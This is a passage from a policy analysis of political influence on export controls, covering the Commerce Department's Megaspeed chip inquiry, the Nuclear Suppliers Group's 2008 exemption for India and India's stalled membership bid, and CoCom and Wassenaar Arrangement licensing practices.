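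BIS opened its inquiry in 2024. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that American authorities asked for records on Megaspeed late that year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*. In May 2025 BIS asked for a much broader set of sales records. So by the summer Nvidia had an ordinary reason to talk to the investigators, and also an interest in learning what they had found.

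The following account comes mainly from a New York Times report by Ana Swanson and Devlin Barrett, published on 9 November 2026. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Teter emailed the agents in August 2025 to tell them Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler. According to a Commerce official who spoke to the newspaper, Kessler replied that they should handle the case strictly by the book. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the case.

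Some officials thought Kessler's contact with Nvidia could taint the case, so they moved it to the Justice Department to protect it, according to the newspaper's sources in the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). That explanation is nearly the opposite of a favour to Nvidia, which the sequence of events might suggest. The Justice Department is now running a criminal inquiry, which threatens Megaspeed more than an administrative one would. If the sources are right, the original investigators lost the case because of the contact, even though nobody had ordered them to be lenient.

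YAC News, drawing on an article carried by Yahoo Finance, reported that in 2025 someone at Commerce told the investigating agents to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The instruction came weeks after Teter had telephoned Kessler. The agents were also ordered not to name Megaspeed in outside communications. Commerce has not said who gave either order or whether the orders slowed the case.

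Agencies sometimes route contact with a company through one person to prevent leaks and mixed messages. Kessler was a poor choice because he is a political appointee whose bureau was also deciding whether Nvidia could sell chips to China. He would have learned what the agents wanted to ask the company, and he could have delayed their questions without refusing any. But YAC News itself points out that the order of events does not prove that the call led to the instruction. Nvidia says Teter called to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. A BIS spokesman said that the bureau "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at a record level.

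Singapore's government asked the United States for help with its own investigation in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). American prosecutors may have had good reasons to guard their evidence. But only Singapore's authorities could readily inspect a company there, so the limited help probably weakened the check on where the chips went.

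### Three approvals from the president

While the criminal inquiry continued, officials argued about restricting companies suspected of diverting chips. Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, for the news site Axios, that Trump approved action in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, but Commerce did not carry it out. Their six unnamed senior sources had heard the discussions or been briefed on them. One source said that in May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler to act, "and they were refusing".

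In the sources' account of the November meetings, Bessent, Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer all wanted the controls. Lutnick warned that they "will start a trade war with China". Trump phoned Elon Musk, who runs an AI company and supported the controls, and then told the group to go ahead. Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to come back with some options, but the others told him that the president had already decided.

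Commerce spokeswoman Kristen Eichamer denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and would not immediately comment on the other allegations. The sources seem to have come largely from the side that won the argument, so they had a reason to portray Lutnick as defying the president. One of them said Lutnick had previously met Trump in private to change his mind. If Trump did change his mind, Commerce was following his latest wishes when it held back after May and August. According to Public Trust Tracker, Trump said of Lutnick on 16 November, "He might have delayed it".

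The first of two official actions followed on 15 November, when BIS released its rule on remote access to advanced chips. The first sentence of its press release said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Agencies often help draft one another's rules, but it is unusual for the issuing agency to disclaim authorship so prominently. The statement fits the claim that Commerce had resisted and others took over the work. It could also mean that the White House wanted a different team to write the rule while lawmakers were examining Commerce's dealings with Nvidia.

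On 23 November BIS filed a notice adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Any application to supply them now faces a presumption of denial. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, but it did not say that diversion had occurred. BIS could therefore have listed Megaspeed as soon as officials judged the risk serious enough, without waiting for proof of smuggling.

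Commerce might have had an investigative reason to wait, since a listing can prompt a suspect to hide evidence. That reason weakened after newspapers reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed was under investigation. The more obvious change in November 2026 was publicity, though officials may also have received new evidence from the criminal inquiry. The notice contains no sign of any.

It is less clear why the other departments did not force the issue earlier. Any member of the End-User Review Committee could have demanded a vote on Megaspeed, and State, Defense and Treasury would have held three of the five votes if Treasury took part. Either nobody demanded a vote, or Commerce could hold up the result because it chairs the committee and publishes the list. Bessent seemed to suggest the second when he said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen".

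Lutnick's reported warning about a trade war was a diplomatic and commercial argument, which officials may legitimately make. But if that was why Commerce waited, it never told the public. Officials who refuse a licence must state a security or foreign policy reason that others can test, but they can delay without giving any reason. This makes delay harder to recognise as politicized than a bad decision, even when the effect is the same.

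In November, Congress began questioning those involved. Nvidia's Huang was due before three House committees on 1 December. The next day Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, blamed Kessler rather than Lutnick, calling Kessler "the one that's guilty", according to Raw Story's *GOP leader calls out Trump official as 'the one that's guilty'* (2026). Mast can see licensing records that the public cannot, which gives his opinion some weight, but it is still a politician's accusation and not the finding of an investigation.

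The public evidence behind the main claims varies widely in quality.

| Claim | Type of evidence | Response or gap |
|---|---|---|
| The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule | Official record | BIS did not explain why |
| Megaspeed posed a significant risk of diversion | Official record | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| The Justice Department leads a criminal inquiry into Megaspeed | Official record, in a joint statement with Commerce | No charges announced |
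| American authorities sought Megaspeed records in late 2024 | Named testimony, from Teter | None |
| Lutnick delayed action that the president had approved | Six anonymous sources and a tentative remark by Trump | Commerce denied one detail |
| Kessler had H200 sales approved over objections | Two anonymous sources | BIS says several agencies take part |
| Commerce limited investigators' contact with Nvidia | Press reports | BIS says it acted by the book |
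| The 2025 backlog was the longest in three decades | One anonymous official | BIS's average rose only slightly that year |

### Statistical studies of political influence

When a government publishes thousands of similar decisions and names the applicants, researchers can estimate how often political connections affect decisions, which individual cases cannot show. The best American example comes from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. Importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products, and the requests were public.

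Veljko Fotak and colleagues examined 7,015 of these requests in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2025). Officials approved about 15% of them. The researchers estimated how each company's earlier political donations related to approval, allowing for other differences between companies. Companies that gave one standard deviation more to Republicans were about four percentage points more likely to win approval, while those that gave more to Democrats by a similar amount were over three points less likely.

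Four points is a large effect because it raises the average company's chance, 15%, by more than a quarter. Companies that donate may also hire better lawyers and file stronger requests, which would make donations look more useful than they were. But better lawyers should help Democratic donors too, so they do not easily explain why the two parties' donors had opposite results. The study cannot show that officials looked up donations. Companies that gave to Republicans may simply have had better access to people in the administration.

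*Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (2011), by Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu, measured delay directly by statistically modeling how long large US corporate frauds lasted before discovery. It covered frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Companies that lobbied escaped detection for 117 days longer on average than companies that did not, and regulators were 38% less likely to be the ones who caught them. Lobbying may have given companies some protection, or companies that lobby may be better at hiding fraud. The study also leaves out frauds that nobody ever found.

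Neither study concerns BIS, but the bureau ran a similar process when it handled companies' requests for exemptions from the 2018 steel and aluminium tariffs. In 2019 Commerce's inspector general warned of an appearance of improper influence, because department officials had held more than 100 meetings and calls with interested parties without documenting what they discussed. That finding is narrower than a statistical estimate, but it comes from an official investigator with access to the department's files.

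There seems to be no comparable published study of export licences. BIS denied about 760 applications in fiscal 2023, which would be enough to compare the companies that succeeded with those that failed, but researchers lack the names, items and buyers, which the law keeps confidential.

Even with better access, a researcher might mistake a justified refusal for a political one, because the strongest reason to refuse a sale may be an intelligence report the researcher cannot see. Companies also avoid applying when they expect to fail, so the applications on file are not a fair sample of the sales they wanted to make. With the H200, all the approved applications came from Nvidia and AMD, which leaves no unconnected company for comparison.

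Waiting times would be easier to study than outcomes. A researcher with confidential access could compare how long BIS took to review applications for similar items going to the same country, and check whether applications moved faster after an executive met a senior official. Intelligence about a buyer should affect how long a review takes, but there is no obvious reason it would arrive just after such meetings. BIS already records the dates needed for this comparison, so Congress could ask GAO to carry it out without publishing any company's application.

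## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: exemptions and membership by consensus

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group change its rules and admit members only by consensus. Nobody can settle a dispute among them the way an American president can settle one between departments over an export. In 2008 the United States nevertheless persuaded every member to exempt India from the group's most important condition. India applied to join in 2016, and the consensus rule has kept it out since.

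### How the group works

Canada supplied the reactor behind India's 1974 nuclear test without requiring international inspections, partly because it agreed to the sale before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out such inspections, existed. In 1975 seven supplier governments began meeting in London to prevent a repeat. The United States, Britain and Canada wanted to sell only to countries that accepted IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, of all their nuclear activities. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to show that France refused. The group's 1978 guidelines therefore required safeguards on exported items but not on the buyer's other nuclear activities.

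The full group did not meet between 1977 and 1991, and Pakistan took advantage of the gap. As early as 1976, Britain suspected that Pakistan wanted inverters, common electrical devices that can also power the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. Britain had to ask other manufacturing countries one at a time to stop selling them, and coordinating even partial controls took years. Diplomatic concerns were already limiting nuclear controls, without any member casting a veto. According to Stewart, British officials were wary of approaching the Soviet Union because they mainly wanted to keep Pakistan from moving closer to Moscow.

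The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme brought the suppliers back together. France also decided to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear powers and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1992 the group finally made safeguards on all nuclear activities a condition for supplying any country other than those five.

It also added a list of dual-use goods to the original "trigger list" of specifically nuclear items, so called because exporting one triggers the safeguards requirement. A government that refuses a dual-use export notifies the others, which are supposed to consult it before approving such a sale. These notices make it harder for a buyer to try one supplier after another, and for one country's companies to profit from another's caution.

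The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government issues its own licences. Political considerations can therefore affect either the shared rules, which require every member's agreement, or how a single government interprets them without needing the others' consent.

### How India obtained its exemption

India could not meet the 1992 condition. It had nuclear weapons and kept much of its programme closed to inspectors, but the NPT counts it as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it had not tested a device before 1967. In July 2005 President George W. Bush agreed with India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, to work to lift the restrictions on nuclear trade with India. In return, India would separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to the IAEA.

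The following March, Singh promised to place 14 power reactors under safeguards. He left out eight others and two fast breeder reactors, which can produce more weapons-usable material than they consume. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president waive parts of American nuclear law for India. The act set seven requirements, including that the Nuclear Suppliers Group first agree to the trade by consensus.

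The IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement with India on 1 August 2008. Five days later the United States sent the Nuclear Suppliers Group a draft exemption without conditions. An earlier American draft had urged members to seek safeguards on all Indian facilities as soon as possible, but the new one dropped that passage, according to Nukes of Hazard (2008), a blog critical of the deal. On 21 August, the first day of the group's meeting in Vienna, members proposed more than 50 amendments, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland reportedly raised the most serious objections.

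Varadarajan (2008) reported in *India, U.S. agree on amended NSG draft waiver* that American and Indian officials then negotiated over a revised text for 24 hours before giving it to Germany, the group's chair. India had therefore approved the wording of its own exemption before most of the governments that would grant it saw the text. The revision mainly added passages on consultation and exchanging information, according to Arms Control Wonk's *NSG Exemption (Take 2)* (2008).

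The group met again on 4 September, and the meeting ran a day longer than planned. *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* (Sengupta and Mazzetti, 2008) reported that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice made at least two dozen calls over two days, including one to China's foreign minister asking Beijing not to block the deal. Lewis (2008), an arms control scholar, wrote that Bush apparently had to approach President Hu Jintao directly to overcome Chinese opposition.

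On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated that India would continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing. This gave the remaining holdouts, reportedly Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, a reason to agree. Austria said it had accepted the deal after India pledged not to start a new arms race or share nuclear technology, according to VOA. The group adopted the exemption on 6 September. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* quotes a diplomat who told Reuters that "a lot of us felt pressured to some extent".

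The final text gave the resisting governments much less than they had sought, and less than American law required.

| Issue | What resisting governments wanted | What the group adopted | American law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new Indian nuclear test | An automatic end to trade | A meeting if any member thinks one necessary | Exports stop unless the president grants a waiver |
| Enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material | A ban on sales to India | The existing policy of restraint | Sales only to multinational facilities or approved international programmes |
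| An additional protocol, giving inspectors wider access | A requirement that India negotiate one | A note that India had promised to sign one | Substantial progress towards one before trade begins |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) described its decision as "based on" India's commitments, but "without prejudice to national positions thereon", so members could interpret it differently. New Zealand declared that an Indian nuclear test would void the exemption, and Japan and Ireland made similar statements. Any supplier could stop its own sales, but the group could end the exemption only by consensus, so a single government that wanted to sell reactors could keep it in force.

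Congress also had to approve the American agreement with India. On 10 September Bush certified that India had filed a declaration of its civilian facilities with the IAEA, one of the steps the Hyde Act required. Eight days later an IAEA spokesperson said that India had not yet filed it, according to the Arms Control Association. India had circulated a general plan, which the administration may have considered sufficient. Congress did not wait for the declaration and required only that the eventual list not be "materially inconsistent" with one that India had given its own parliament in 2006. The House approved the agreement by 298 votes to 117 and the Senate by 86 to 13.

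### Security, trade and the balance with China

Supporters argued that the exemption would help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Three decades of isolation had not made India disarm, and the deal would bring more of its reactors under inspection and align its export controls with the group's. Lalit Mansingh, a former Indian ambassador to Washington, told the New York Times that it was better to have India "inside the tent". India also promised not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. Keeping that promise would matter more to other countries' safety than inspecting a few Indian power stations.

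Daryl Kimball, who led the Arms Control Association, called the decision a "nonproliferation disaster". Kimball (2008) argued that India had taken on none of the treaty's legal duties and that many of its promises restated existing policy. He also warned that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs and encourage Pakistan to build more. The argument about fuel has some merit because India was short of uranium for its reactors, and safeguards on imported fuel do not limit what a country does with the uranium it mines. India has not tested a weapon since the exemption, but it had already gone ten years without a test, so the exemption may have had little effect on its restraint.

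The strategic and commercial reasons were more direct. The Bush administration wanted closer ties with a country that could balance China's power. The State Department projected that India would import at least eight reactors by 2012, and France and Russia had already negotiated supply agreements that they could carry out only with the group's approval. Five days after the decision, India said it had told Washington that it intended to buy American technology and was also finalising agreements with France and Russia, according to the Embassy of India's *Remarks to the media by MEA Official Spokesperson* (2008).

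Some commercial interests favoured a stricter text. Representative Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that an exemption without the Hyde Act's conditions would put American companies at a disadvantage. *Frequently Asked Questions about India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Next Steps* (Squassoni, 2008) explained that if India tested again, American companies would have to stop selling while foreign competitors could continue. The administration resisted conditions that would have bound foreign suppliers to rules like its own, which suggests that it cared more about its relationship with India than about protecting American sales.

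The United States probably would not have spent three years seeking the same exemption for a small country with India's nuclear record but little strategic value. Israel, which is also outside the treaty, reportedly proposed general criteria in 2007 that might have allowed it to trade, but the group did not adopt them. The comparison is imperfect because Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and had offered no similar plan to separate its facilities. Still, the group exempted India by name instead of setting conditions that other countries could try to meet.

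Under the definition of politicization used here, the exemption counts as changing the criteria, and the change was only partly disguised. Bush and Singh spoke openly about their partnership, and the group's decision mentions India's energy needs. But the decision does not mention China or reactor sales, and it presents the change mainly as a response to India's non-proliferation commitments. A stronger India might make Asia safer, as supporters believed, but that would not reduce the danger that nuclear trade might help a country make bombs, which the safeguards condition addressed.

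To win Berman's support for a quick vote, Rice promised to give the "highest priority" to a ban on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, the most sensitive kind, to countries outside the treaty. The group adopted that restriction in 2011. It remains in the guidelines reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), so India's exemption does not make it eligible for that technology.

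Individual governments also kept their own policies. In 2008 Australian officials indicated they would not sell uranium to India because India did not accept safeguards on its whole nuclear programme. Australia did not agree to sell India uranium until July 2026, according to *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026).

### Russian fuel and Chinese reactors

Governments have sometimes avoided the need for an exemption by claiming that the existing rules already allowed a sale. India's Tarapur power station has two American-built reactors that run on imported enriched uranium. After the United States stopped supplying the fuel, France and later China provided it. Russia sent more in 2001, although the 1992 condition applied by then.

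Russia relied on a clause that permits sales to a country without full safeguards "in exceptional cases" when they are essential for operating an existing facility safely. But a reactor without fresh fuel can shut down, so a shortage threatens the electricity supply more obviously than safety. According to the US State Department, 32 of the 34 governments at a meeting in December 2000 expressed concern that the sale would break Russia's commitments. They could not stop the shipment, because the guidelines require a supplier using this clause only to inform the other members and, if appropriate, consult them.

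Russia halted the supplies in 2004, citing the group's rules, then announced in 2006 that it would send more under the same clause. By then the United States was seeking a much broader exception for India, which made it harder for Washington to insist on a strict reading.

The condition does not apply to agreements that a government made before it joined the group. China joined in 2004, after it had built one reactor at Chashma in Pakistan and agreed to build a second. Members generally accepted that it could finish the second. China later began building two more there and argued that an agreement from before 2004 covered them too. American officials replied that China had not mentioned further reactors when it described its existing commitments on joining, and that the new ones needed an exemption.

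China did not seek one. Both reactors were operating by 2017, two much larger ones near Karachi followed, and construction of a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024. China has not published the agreement it relies on, so outsiders cannot check how many reactors it covers. The older-contracts clause is sensible because few governments would join if they had to break their contracts first. But it becomes a continuing exemption if a supplier can keep adding projects to an old agreement.

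The Indian and Pakistani reactors in these disputes are under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors can check whether fuel is being diverted. The main loss was the pressure that the 1992 condition was meant to put on buyers to open their whole nuclear programmes to inspection. Russia and China also had commercial and diplomatic reasons for the sales, but neither had to defend them because each presented its decision as an interpretation of the rules.

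### Why India remains outside the group

India applied to join in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later. India could already buy nuclear goods, but as a non-member it could not block rule changes that put it at a disadvantage, such as the 2011 restriction on enrichment technology. Under the 2008 decision, the chair consults India about proposed changes, but India has no vote on them.

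The group's guidance for admitting members lists factors that governments "should" consider. These factors include the ability to supply controlled items, effective export controls, and membership of the NPT or an equivalent agreement. India argued that these were considerations rather than strict requirements, and pointed out that France had belonged to the group for years before joining the treaty. China replied that France, as a founder, had never needed admission.

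When the members met in Seoul in June 2016, China's chief negotiator, Wang Qun, insisted that applicants must be parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India complained that "one country" had persistently raised procedural obstacles. According to NDTV, the members agreed only to keep discussing the participation of countries outside the treaty. China later proposed that the group agree on criteria for all such countries before considering particular applicants.

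That approach would treat India and Pakistan alike, which suited China as Pakistan's close partner and India's rival. China's record also weakens its appeal to principle, because it had accepted the exemption for India in 2008 and was building reactors in Pakistan while insisting on the importance of the treaty. But several other governments also reportedly had doubts about admitting India without agreed criteria. There was a practical reason to consider both applicants together as well, since India could block Pakistan indefinitely once it was a member.

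In December 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chair of the group, circulated draft membership criteria for any country outside the treaty. The draft listed nine commitments, including separating civilian from military facilities, accepting safeguards on the civilian ones and not testing nuclear weapons. It also proposed that a newly admitted country should not block another applicant from outside the treaty. Kimball objected that the commitments were vague and that India could claim to have met them already. Pakistan considered them tailored to India, which had taken many of the same steps to obtain its exemption.

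Their argument shows why neutral criteria are hard to write once everyone knows the applicants. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, which gave members reasons for caution about Pakistan that did not apply to India. A criterion based on past exports would have had a clear security purpose, but it would also have decided between the two countries in advance. The group has not adopted separate criteria for countries outside the treaty.

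India's government told parliament in July 2025 that its application to join the group was still under consideration, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (2025). The government understood that no member explicitly opposed India, but that some had raised procedural objections, "ostensibly" because India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said it had no plan to sign. The group's annual plenary had ended in Cape Town six days before the government's statement. The *Chair’s Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), from South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO), did not mention India or new members. In June 2026 India was still collecting expressions of support, including one from Slovakia, according to the Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms “constructive approach” for India’s Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*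 (2026).

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says India and Pakistan have been "denied" membership, while India calls its application pending. In practice, a pending application differs little from a denied one, and the same is true of an export licence application that BIS leaves pending.

### Obtaining an exception and blocking an applicant

The exemption and the membership dispute are different failures. In 2008 a powerful government obtained for India, its partner, an exception that relaxed a condition meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Since 2016 at least one government has kept India out of the group, possibly because of rivalry. The membership dispute has a smaller direct effect on security, because India has promised to follow the guidelines anyway. Its main harm is that India, a significant nuclear supplier, has no part in making the rules and less reason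 to feel bound by them.

The consensus rule did not prevent the first failure. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted the exemption, and each had the same formal veto as China, but using it alone would have meant a serious quarrel with both Washington and New Delhi. They gave way within three days. China has maintained its objection to India's membership for a decade, even though the Obama administration also supported India's application. Russia has likewise used its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A veto therefore protects a rule only if the governments that believe in the rule can withstand pressure to drop their objections.

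### The group's routine work

Most of the group's work attracts far less attention. Between 2010 and 2013 its technical experts reviewed both control lists, and members agreed on 54 amendments. They made further changes each year from 2023 to 2025. In 2025, for example, they adjusted the temperature range in the entry for turboexpanders, which cool gas by letting it expand, and added helium to that entry, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026). In 2024 they completed a five-year review of enrichment technology and concluded that the special arrangements for new types needed no change, according to *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026).

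The group has also closed some larger gaps. In 2004 members agreed to control unlisted goods that might contribute to a weapons programme. In 2005 they created a procedure for suspending nuclear trade with countries that break their safeguards agreements.

Suppliers have shown restraint in individual sales too. France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in the 1970s, at some commercial cost. During the 2008 negotiations, governments said they did not intend to sell India enrichment or reprocessing technology, although the exemption did not specifically ban such sales. According to the group's account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), its members have refused few sales to NPT countries, and almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If so, ordinary licensing has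 mostly followed the group's stated purpose. Outsiders cannot easily check this because members keep their discussions confidential.

Britain's difficulty in stopping inverter sales to Pakistan is better evidence of the group's value, because it shows how slowly suppliers acted when they had no regular meetings or shared dual-use list. Technical changes are also easier to agree on than exemptions, since a new temperature limit rarely gives one government a clear victory over another. The group's members, including Russia and Ukraine, agreed on list changes in 2023, 2024 and 2025 while those two countries were at war.

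## CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement: allied vetoes and national discretion

Governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group license their own exports. Under CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War embargo committee, a French company could sell an embargoed computer to the Soviet Union only if every other member consented. CoCom is therefore the closest precedent in export control for an international body that approves AI workloads one at a time.

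### How CoCom approved exceptions

CoCom began work in Paris in January 1950 and had 15 members by 1953, including Canada, Japan and most of Western Europe. It had no treaty and no power to punish violations, and it kept its proceedings secret, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. CoCom kept separate lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, because it covered dual-use items such as computers and jet engines.

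CoCom members agreed not to sell the most sensitive industrial items to communist countries, but could make exceptions for particular sales. The company first applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it sent the request to CoCom, where representatives met weekly and a single objection could block it. The committee was supposed to decide within 18 days. If it did not, it had another two weeks, after which the requesting government could allow further extensions of a week at a time.

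CoCom's decisions were not legally binding, so a government could go ahead with a rejected sale by citing its national interest. A State Department official estimated that governments had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often they kept a difficult case away from the committee, either by deciding they did not need to submit it or by settling it with other governments at a high level. Britain did so when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. The most political cases may therefore be missing from CoCom's statistics.

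The figures for 1974 to 1977 show that the committee refused few requests, and none from the United States.

| Year | All requests | American requests | American share | Requests refused | American requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 41% | 12 | 0 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 44% | 22 | 0 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 43% | 36 | 0 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 39% | 31 | 0 |

Over the four years, the other members had about 3% of their requests refused. In one of those years, 1977, the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed.

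This imbalance may have innocent explanations. American companies led the world in computers, which made up 63% of the value of approved exceptions in 1977, so they had more reason to apply. American officials also applied stricter national rules before sending requests to Paris, and weak cases probably failed at that stage. But the other governments may also have hesitated to oppose the country that guaranteed their defence, and the figures do not show how much each factor mattered.

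### Complaints about American motives

The United States also missed CoCom's deadlines more often than any other member. GAO examined 76 requests that other members submitted to Washington in 1977. It found that the American delegation often could not explain why a review was taking so long, and that some US export control officials did not know the deadlines existed. Allied companies faced a second American review if their products contained American technology, because the Commerce Department required a licence to re-export it.

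Some foreign officials and businesspeople suspected that Washington was holding up their sales to help American competitors. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom members objected to a rival's advanced product until they could make one themselves, then dropped their objections.

In 1975, for example, the United States and Britain objected to a West German company's plan to build a $600 million nuclear power station at Kaliningrad, in the Soviet Union. They said the Soviet Union had not accepted international inspections of its nuclear facilities. West Germany abandoned the project the following year, officially because of a disagreement over supplying electricity to West Berlin. Some Europeans thought the American objection was meant to protect Westinghouse, which had competed with the German company elsewhere and was reportedly interested in the Soviet deal.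 But a CoCom refusal would also have made it harder for Westinghouse to sell reactors to the Soviet Union later.

Europeans raised a similar suspicion over a computer for the Soviet news agency TASS. President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence in July 1978, then reversed the policy in April 1979. Critics said that Washington had delayed the sale until foreign competitors gave up, but a French company eventually won the contract. West German officials complained, more persuasively, that American decisions on re-exports could depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. Licences would then depend on diplomacy, even if American companies gained no advantage.

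For *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, investigated whether Washington had used the CoCom process for unfair commercial advantage. By then the United States was submitting most of the exception requests. Many people abroad saw this as an attempt to reach the market first, while Americans saw it as evidence that their companies followed the rules more carefully. The panel looked for evidence of unfair advantage, especially during its visits to Europe and Asia, and found none.

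An American panel could have missed favours hidden in confidential files, but its finding fits earlier evidence that reviews in Washington were slow and poorly coordinated. By 1979 Europeans themselves were increasingly blaming procedure for the delays. The more lasting problem was that an allied company with a stalled application could not tell whether officials were studying its product or protecting a competitor.

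CoCom's procedure also gave companies a way to learn about their rivals. Smaller members' governments often lacked technical experts, so they asked industry advisers to assess foreign applications. Officials removed proprietary details first, but other members still suspected these governments of passing on useful information about competitors' sales. Proposals to give CoCom more technical staff would have reduced the dependence on industry advisers.

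### Afghanistan, Poland and China

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded the other CoCom members to stop granting the Soviets exceptions for items under the general embargo. A fixed rule replaced case-by-case review, leaving companies less room to lobby over particular sales but also blocking sales that members might have considered safe.

The new rule was partly a punishment for the invasion. The invasion gave members new evidence about how the Soviet army might be used, but it did not make a computer more useful to that army. Members could still grant exceptions for Eastern Europe, although West German officials had warned in 1979 against treating those countries differently, because technology sold there might reach the Soviet Union.

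Washington also tried to bring broader sanctions into CoCom. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, it proposed an embargo on complete industrial projects worth more than $100 million, and after Poland imposed martial law in 1981, it proposed adding oil and gas equipment to the control list. The National Academies panel said that allies usually resisted such initiatives. It recommended that governments agree on foreign policy sanctions elsewhere, such as in NATO, so that CoCom could concentrate on military risk.

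Washington had already gone through NATO in 1962 to stop allies from selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, because it expected Britain to block the measure in CoCom. West German companies cancelled their contracts, but the change of forum did not persuade the governments that disagreed, and Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling similar pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make more pipe itself.

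CoCom, by contrast, relaxed its controls on China. From the end of 1985, members could sell China certain equipment in 27 categories without asking one another first, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987). Western governments had come to see China as less dangerous after it changed its foreign and economic policies. West German officials had feared that special treatment for China might break up CoCom, but the organisation survived.

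By then CoCom had several levels of review for all its controlled destinations. The most advanced items needed unanimous approval. For some others, a government only had to notify the committee 30 days before shipment. It could approve the least sensitive items itself and report statistics afterwards. These levels limited how many sales one member could block.

Removing an item from the control list still required unanimity. The panel considered this a mistake, because if one member vetoed a removal, governments that no longer believed in the control might keep it on paper but enforce it badly, which could weaken the embargo. It wanted members to keep the unanimity rule only for additions.

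### What changed in 1996

As the Soviet bloc collapsed, support for controlling less advanced dual-use goods weakened. The National Academies proposed in *Elements of a New Response* (1991) that CoCom move from an embargo with exceptions to approving sales under verifiable end-use conditions. The members eventually chose a looser system. They closed CoCom in 1994 and kept their existing restrictions while negotiating a successor. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the members also wanted to remove obstacles to Russia's access to high-technology trade.

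The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, included Russia and had no list of enemy countries. Each member government makes its own licensing decisions, so Italy may approve the sale of a laser to a foreign factory that Japan has refused to supply.

The members do share information about refusals. A government should report each refusal within 60 days for the more sensitive dual-use items, and report totals twice a year for the rest. If it approves an essentially identical sale of a sensitive item within three years of another member's refusal, it must tell the others. Unlike in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it can wait until after it has approved the licence to do so.

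Under national discretion, a government can no longer delay a rival's sale by objecting to it, which was the main abuse CoCom members had accused one another of. Exporters also no longer need to send details of their business to every other member. Trade and diplomacy can still influence a licence, but mostly within the exporter's own government. The American licensing disputes over Huawei and AI chips happened under this system.

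The members gave up a good deal of control in return. A buyer refused by one supplier can try a less cautious one, and notice of the refusal may arrive only after the sale. *Wassenaar Failure*, in the trade magazine American Machinist, said it was hard to see that the Arrangement served any useful purpose in export control. That is too harsh, because countries outside the Arrangement, including Singapore, Taiwan and Israel, have adopted similar controls. Common lists help officials in different countries apply the same technical limits, even when they reach different decisions about a buyer.

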